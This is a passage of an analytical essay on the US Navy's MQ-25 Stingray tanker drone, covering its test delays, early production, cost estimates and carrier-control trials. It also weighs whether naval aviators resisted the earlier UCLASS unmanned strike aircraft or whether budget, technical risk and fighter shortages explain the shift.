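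Navy leaders kept promising earlier dates. According to Aviation Today (2026), officials said in 2024 that the MQ-25 would be operational in 2026. In early 2025 Vice Admiral Daniel Cheever, then head of naval aviation, promised a first flight that year and carrier trials in 2026.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) attributes the latest delays to manufacturing problems. Boeing had trouble building the first test aircraft, including with wire testing and vibration monitoring, and some parts were hard to qualify for use. A machinists' strike in St. Louis from August to November 2025 added an estimated seven months to the production of test aircraft. Some components had also become obsolete before the MQ-25 entered production. The program had resolved two of seven such cases and was working on the other five.

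These problems weaken the case for the tanker as a quick solution to the fighter shortage, since Super Hornets will have to keep refueling other aircraft for several years longer than the Navy planned. They do not show that a stealth bomber would have arrived any sooner, because it would have needed many of the same parts and tests, along with stealth coatings, weapons and better sensors.

The first flight, on April 25, 2026, lasted about two hours. The aircraft taxied, took off, flew and landed autonomously at MidAmerica St. Louis Airport in Illinois, while operators sent commands from a ground station. On July 10 Boeing announced a second flight, in which the aircraft flew with its landing gear both up and down (*MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight*, 2026).

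### Production before the end of testing

The inspector general warned in 2023 that the Navy planned to start production before it had tested the aircraft enough. The Navy also planned to declare the MQ-25 operational before completing operational tests, which check whether ordinary Navy personnel can use it for its missions. Officials justified both plans by saying the Navy urgently needed the tanker. The inspector general recommended that they either wait for the tests or explain how they would deal with the risks. The Navy later updated its risk assessment and delayed some decisions.

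One of these was the decision to start production, which the Navy put off until after the first flight. It approved production in May 2026, when only one of its own MQ-25s had flown. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, had earlier judged that there was too little data for the decision, because the Navy had not completed an adequate operational assessment with production-standard aircraft or a production-standard ground station. A few weeks of flight testing could not have supplied the missing data.

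In September the Navy gave Boeing a $562 million contract for three aircraft and for slow-to-make parts for three more, which puts the price of one aircraft between about $94 million and $187 million. Boeing is due to deliver the first of these aircraft in 2029. The Navy has requested $1.75 billion for the program for fiscal year 2027, including another three aircraft, and Janes reports that the Navy plans to buy 29 over the multi-year budget plan.

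The small first order limits how many aircraft Boeing would have to modify if tests revealed a fault. The schedule is a bigger worry. The Navy plans to finish developmental testing in early 2028 and cybersecurity testing that October. The first production aircraft should then arrive in the same year the Navy hopes to declare the MQ-25 operational, so another long delay would probably push the declaration into the 2030s.

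The cost is also uncertain. In 2023 the inspector general reported an estimate of $16.5 billion for 76 aircraft, including $3.1 billion for development. By April 2026 the Pentagon's estimate was $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million per aircraft. GAO's 2026 figures are $16.6 billion in total and $218 million per aircraft, the latter up 4 percent from a year earlier.

GAO leaves out military construction and uses fiscal year 2025 dollars. The inspector general had estimated construction at less than $750 million, so it explains only part of the $2.8 billion gap between the two 2026 totals. Different treatment of inflation probably accounts for much of the rest.

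Both averages include development, so it would be misleading to compare them with the $50 million the Navy was once willing to pay to build one UCLASS aircraft. A better comparison would use Boeing's actual manufacturing costs, but the fixed-price development contract did not give the Navy access to them. GAO reported in July that the program office was still trying to get better data.

### Control from a carrier, but no carrier flights

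On October 19, 2026, the Navy announced that the carrier USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, had controlled an MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away in Illinois. Operators used the ship's control station and a satellite network in low Earth orbit, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). The Navy did not say that the aircraft was flying. The test showed that the ship could connect to the drone and send it commands, but not that the drone could take off from a carrier or land on one.

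The control station is also a link between the MQ-25 program and UCLASS. Mulloy said in 2016 that the Navy would keep most of UCLASS's work on carrier integration and control, and use it for later drones as well. The Navy installed the first station on the USS George H.W. Bush in 2024. In 2026 the USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first fully operational carrier able to work with the MQ-25.

As of November 2026, flight trials from a carrier had not begun. That month, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time. "First" here applies to the Navy's own aircraft, since the T1 demonstrator had already been aboard carriers twice. In December 2021, crews tested T1's remote controls and moved it around a flight deck. D'Urso's *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked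 on USS Nimitz* (2026) reported that T1 was also on the Nimitz for a fleet exercise in 2026, where the Navy photographed it among Super Hornets.

After the flights in Illinois, the MQ-25A is to move to Patuxent River to prepare for carrier trials, according to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026). In April the Navy planned to make that move before the end of the year. In late October the first aircraft was still based in Illinois, where Boeing had just brought a second one for final assembly (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* reported the same month that trials of precision landing and flight in a carrier's airspace were still to come. The X-47B had done both by the summer of 2013.

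### Models with anti-ship missiles

TWZ's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier-Based Uncrewed Tanker Ground Testing Now Underway* includes a photograph of a Boeing scale model of the MQ-25 carrying two Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles. No MQ-25 has flown with these weapons. Naval News presents such models as part of a broader shift toward using drones to extend the carrier's striking range.

The current program's missions are refueling and surveillance. GAO describes the surveillance role as identifying and reporting surface targets, which could help other aircraft or ships attack them. The Navy announced a "limited strike" capability in February 2016, but the aircraft it is buying does not yet have it, and neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service lists an armed version in the program. Aviation Week reports that the Navy and Boeing are considering further roles, but these are not funded requirements.

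## Did the Navy resist an unmanned combat aircraft?

In 2011 the Navy planned a drone that could survive in defended airspace, and by 2016 it was planning one that would refuel crewed fighters. Several critics argued that the plan changed partly because naval aviators, or the Navy as a bureaucracy, did not want an unmanned aircraft that could do a fighter pilot's job, and not only because of budget decisions. Claims about motive are harder to check than claims about range or cost, and the critics do not all allege the same motive.

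### The case for resistance

In his opening statement at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2014, Randy Forbes argued that disruptive ideas "are often first opposed by organizations and bureaucracies" that prefer the status quo. He cited the shifts from cavalry to mechanized forces, from sail to steam and from battleships to naval aviation, and concluded that Congress had to push the services. He did not point to any officer or document in the UCLASS program as evidence of resistance. His examples are also all innovations that succeeded, and a fairer list would include ideas that the services were right to reject.

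In *Innovation Lost* (2016), a National Defense University paper, Turner and Wickert tried to show that the pattern applied to UCLASS. In their account, the Navy diluted the requirements over five years, from a stealthy combat aircraft to a less stealthy surveillance drone and finally to a tanker. They identify the cause by ruling out two others. The first is that the technology was not ready or met no need, which they reject because the Pentagon had spent fifteen years and more than $1 billion proving it. The second is that nothing carried the technology from research into a funded program, which they reject because the Joint Requirements Oversight Council had approved the aircraft and Congress was willing to pay for it. They conclude that the cause was bureaucratic resistance, driven by the pull of the status quo.

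Turner and Wickert base their explanation on the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that organizations welcome inventions that help with their existing tasks and resist those that change the tasks. Before the Second World War, many navies bought airplanes mainly to scout for their battleships. Turner and Wickert think the US Navy did much the same when it chose a drone to refuel its fighters.

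The process of elimination has weaknesses. The X-47B program had not tested weapons, combat sensors or target selection, and a year of extra money from Congress does not amount to a funded program. Turner and Wickert also write that the Navy sought the council's approval for weaker requirements in 2012, whereas GAO found that the council had told the Navy to cut requirements it could not afford. Finally, their "status quo" category includes both self-interest and honest disagreement about whether the aircraft was needed, so ruling out every other explanation would not show which of the two motivated the Navy.

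Paul Scharre, who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon before joining CNAS, puts more weight on identity. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014), he argues that the services accept drones for niche jobs such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal but resist them in the roles their members define themselves by. He cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to ignore information that would put them at odds with a group they depend on.

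Scharre's best evidence is a comparison of two almost identical drones, the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle. Air Force officers flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit. Enlisted soldiers directed the Gray Eagle from a console, and it took off and landed automatically. The Air Force resisted letting one person control several drones, even after Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to the technology in 2010. The Army accepted that idea but resisted flying its drones remotely from the United States, because soldiers expect to deploy to war. Technology can hardly explain these differences, so culture probably does. But the comparison does not cover the Navy, and Scharre's only evidence about the Navy is its past resistance to steam power.

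Four years later, Scharre (2018) applied the argument to naval aviation in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare*. He told Congress that the Navy was buying a drone for refueling but not for strike, which fit a pattern across the services of using robots for support rather than combat. One reason he gave was that existing programs have Pentagon offices and contractors to defend them and provide jobs in congressional districts, while new programs have few such advocates. This would have put UCLASS at a disadvantage against the F-35C even if no aviator had felt threatened by it.

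Scharre denied that the problem was a lack of money. He noted that the Navy's base budget grew 22 percent in real terms from 2001 to 2008, while the number of combat ships fell by 10 percent. These figures suggest that the Navy spent poorly, but they end three years before UCLASS began, so they don't show what the Navy could afford in 2013 or 2016.

### The retirement of the X-47Bs

In April 2015, days after the refueling test, the Navy was planning to retire both X-47Bs. Scharre (2015), in *Protect the X-47B to safeguard innovation*, objected that they had used only 20 percent of their service life. He compared the plan to the Wright brothers burning their airplane after its first flight. The Navy said it had completed the demonstration. Scharre replied that it was complete only because the Navy had decided to stop. Turner and Wickert add that Congress authorized more money for the X-47B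 although the Navy explicitly did not want it.

The X-47Bs' unused flying hours alone did not justify keeping them in the air. The aircraft lacked stealth coatings and combat sensors, and Vice Admiral Grosklags had told the House that their proprietary landing system would need major changes for regular use. The Navy planned to use a different landing system that would also serve the F-35. Still, more flights could have taught crews how to operate drones alongside the rest of the air wing, or tested several drones together, as Ehrhard and Work had wanted.

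The retirement is therefore decent evidence that the Navy gave this work a low priority. It does little to show hostility, since the Navy had recently paid for extra time at sea and the refueling test. The Navy also put the aircraft in storage in July 2015 for possible later use, according to *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), an Air Force officer's dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School.

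### What insiders said about motive

The most direct evidence from the time of the dispute is Robert Martinage's written answer to the House Armed Services Committee after the hearing. Martinage, who had recently left the Navy Department, described a "highly contentious" debate inside the Pentagon among four camps. One wanted a counterterrorism drone in case the United States lost bases on land. Another wanted better surveillance around the carrier. A third would accept weaker requirements to reduce "bureaucratic and cultural resistance within the naval aviation community" and get some kind of drone onto the deck. Martinage belonged to the fourth, which wanted a stealthy strike aircraft.

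Martinage was in a position to know, but he named nobody and was arguing for his own side. The officials in the third group also wanted a carrier drone, and were making concessions because they expected others to resist. If Martinage was right, aviators could have weakened the requirements without formally opposing the program. But by his own account, two of the other groups had reasons unrelated to aviators' attitudes for wanting a surveillance drone.

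Grant studied ten Air Force and Navy drone programs and interviewed officers who had worked in or around naval aviation. The officers broadly agreed that a bias toward crewed aircraft had affected which drones the Navy adopted. Carrier pilots are graded on their landings, and a drone that lands itself threatens a skill that brings them status. Grant also found limits to the aviators' influence. They share power with officers who command surface ships, and UCLASS divided aviators because it combined surveillance with strike.

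These interviews took place around the end of 2019, so they are better evidence of attitudes than of who changed a particular requirement in 2012. The point about landings would also apply to the MQ-25, which is meant to land itself on a carrier, yet the Navy has spent years trying to get it onto one. If aviators' identity did shape the outcome, they were probably protecting combat flying.

### Explanations that do not require resistance

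Money was the official reason throughout. Brigadier General Guastella told Forbes that the Pentagon faced a trillion dollars of budget pressure over ten years. There is some evidence that this was more than a pretext. GAO had separately reported that the Navy's cost estimate exceeded its planned funding. After the tanker decision, even Forbes, the program's leading critic in the House, said that cost constraints ruled out the investment "for now", in an interview that Turner and Wickert quote.

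Grant's interviews suggest a practical reason why the Navy ranked a strike drone below other aircraft, which a tight budget does not explain. Captain Wallace, a former air wing commander, told him that from about 2009 the carriers had growing problems with reactors, catapults and elevators. The Navy also extended deployments, which wore out fighters faster. It had ten air wings on paper but, in Grant's summary, closer to half that capability. This gave the Navy good reason to put fighters first, whatever its pilots thought of drones.

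The Joint Staff also believed that other aircraft could hit the most distant targets. Forbes asked Martinage whether the Air Force's plan for 80 to 100 new bombers made a carrier strike drone unnecessary. Martinage replied that carriers do not need permission to use foreign bases and can attack from directions an enemy does not expect. These are real advantages, but the drone would still be a second way to strike the same targets, and a second way is easier to cut when money is short.

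Technical risk was another concern. Mark Andress said the Navy had left the more demanding requirements out of the first aircraft partly because of the risk of operating it from a carrier. Martinage, however, considered the necessary technologies proven, and Bryan McGrath complained of an "implicit sense that we cannot do hard things well anymore". The MQ-25's record since then supports the Navy on this point. Boeing's demonstrator flew in 2019, but the first of the Navy's own MQ-25s did not fly until almost eight years after the Navy chose Boeing, although the MQ-25 is a less demanding aircraft than the one the critics wanted.

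Captain Edward McCabe, a naval aviator, told Grant that officers expect near perfection from an armed drone because it might lose contact with the people who approve its attacks. This is a kind of reluctance, but it concerns control of weapons rather than pilots' jobs.

The emphasis on surveillance may have come from the program's sponsoring office as well as from requests by commanders in the field. Andress told the House that he was the "resource and requirements sponsor" for UCLASS, and he worked for the Navy's deputy chief for information dominance, not its director of air warfare. An office concerned with gathering information could have favored a surveillance drone without opposing a combat drone. Grant describes a similar split in the Air Force, where the intelligence and operations staffs competed over whether the Predator should watch areas for long periods or respond to urgent targets.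 The office's influence on UCLASS is an inference from its role. Andress said that the Navy had run many scenarios and found that the most common gap was long-lasting surveillance and strike from the sea.

### A drone without a settled purpose

Grant thinks the Navy never properly decided what a combat drone was for. The X-47 began in 1999 as a DARPA proposal to the Chief of Naval Operations, not as a response to a need the Navy had identified. Vice Admiral Ann Rondeau told him that the Navy had not developed an overall vision of how and why to use drones. He also argues, less convincingly, that officials did not agree about the threat. The Pentagon's strategy reviews had called for ways to overcome anti-access defenses since 2006, and officials disagreed mainly about how urgent the problem was and which aircraft should deal with it.

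The researchers Macdonald and Schneider reach a similar conclusion in the 2025 podcast episode *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*. They say an "identity crisis" derailed the X-47, meaning that the aircraft had too many possible missions, not that pilots feared for their own identity. They date its cancellation to 2016, which confuses the X-47B demonstration with UCLASS. But their explanation fits UCLASS well, because its supporters wanted everything from a counterterrorism drone to a stealth bomber.

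Macdonald and Schneider also see mild resistance. In their view, the Navy tries to give unmanned ships and aircraft missions that help its main forces without threatening those forces' core work. The two explanations can both be true. A drone may lack a clear purpose because each group inside the Navy has removed the purpose it found most threatening. Martinage's account of the third camp suggests this, but no public document shows it.

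### Testing the explanations

If aviators' hostility had been decisive, as the simplest version of the resistance thesis holds, the Navy would probably have used the Air Force's departure from the joint program in 2006 to give up combat drones too. Instead it kept working toward one for another ten years and, as Grant stresses, outlasted the Air Force. But the Pentagon's 2006 review had ordered it to continue, and the unarmed X-47Bs did not take a mission from any fighter squadron. Aviators could have tolerated a demonstration and still opposed the aircraft meant to follow it.

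Several explanations fit the Air Force's decision to leave the joint program. It left to pursue a new bomber, which was closer to its traditional mission. But the program had also lost more than $1 billion of planned funding in 2004, according to Turner and Wickert. General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, said in early 2005 that he wanted an aircraft that met "real requirements" and was more than a novelty. The idea that deep strike could be left to bombers is a weak explanation for this period, because the Navy was told in the same 2006 review to extend the reach of its carriers. It better explains why the Pentagon felt able to drop the Navy's strike drone ten years later.

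The 2016 decision is a better test of whether aviators were resisting, because by then Congress had offered extra money for strike. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 told the Navy to develop "penetrating, air-refuelable" drones for defended airspace. If aviators were resisting, the Navy would have avoided developing them even with the extra money, and that is what happened. But a budget shortage could have produced the same result. The roughly $300 million that Congress added was only about 8 percent of the lowest estimate for developing and fielding even the surveillance version, and Congress had not guaranteed the rest.

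The decision counts more clearly against two of the other explanations. If technical risk had been the main obstacle, the Navy should have welcomed money for more X-47B flights, which could have reduced that risk, but it did not want the money. If the information office or commanders' demand for surveillance had still been driving the program, surveillance should have remained the main mission, but it became secondary to refueling. Both explanations account better for the requirements of 2012 to 2015 than for the choice of a tanker.

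That leaves a preference for crewed fighters, which could come from pilots' identity, the shortage of fighters or the strong position of existing programs. Choosing a tanker is consistent with all three because it frees Super Hornets for combat. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense made the final decision. Turner and Wickert say the office gave in to the Navy, while the Pentagon cited cost. Neither provides internal documents that would settle the matter.

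The Navy's later plans could help separate these motives. In March 2016, weeks after the tanker decision, Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, the director of air warfare, described an F-35 pilot leading three drones from a carrier and controlling a front 100 miles wide. A senior aviator hostile to combat drones would be unlikely to have said this in public. But the drones he described would have operated under a pilot's direction, whereas the critics of UCLASS wanted one that could strike without a fighter nearby. Two years later, Scharre told Congress that the Navy had no program for a stealthy strike drone.

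The services now use the term "collaborative combat aircraft" for drones that fight alongside crewed jets. Macdonald and Schneider reported in 2025 that the Navy was working on such an aircraft with the Air Force and Australia, but was concentrating on missiles for its ships and on unmanned vessels, which had more than $300 million in the fiscal year 2025 budget. They also found a divide between Pacific commanders, who were eager for large numbers of drones, and the Pentagon offices that had to pay for both the drones and crewed ships.

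These plans do not show what the Navy's motive was either. A drone wingman leaves the pilot in charge, and it should cost less than a stealth bomber and add to a limited number of fighters, so the Navy could want one under almost any of the explanations. The Navy's decision on a long-range drone that could strike alone would be a better test. If the Navy had the money and a working carrier drone and still rejected that aircraft, budget and technical risk would no longer be good explanations. The MQ-25 has yet to fly from a carrier, so the Navy has not faced that choice.
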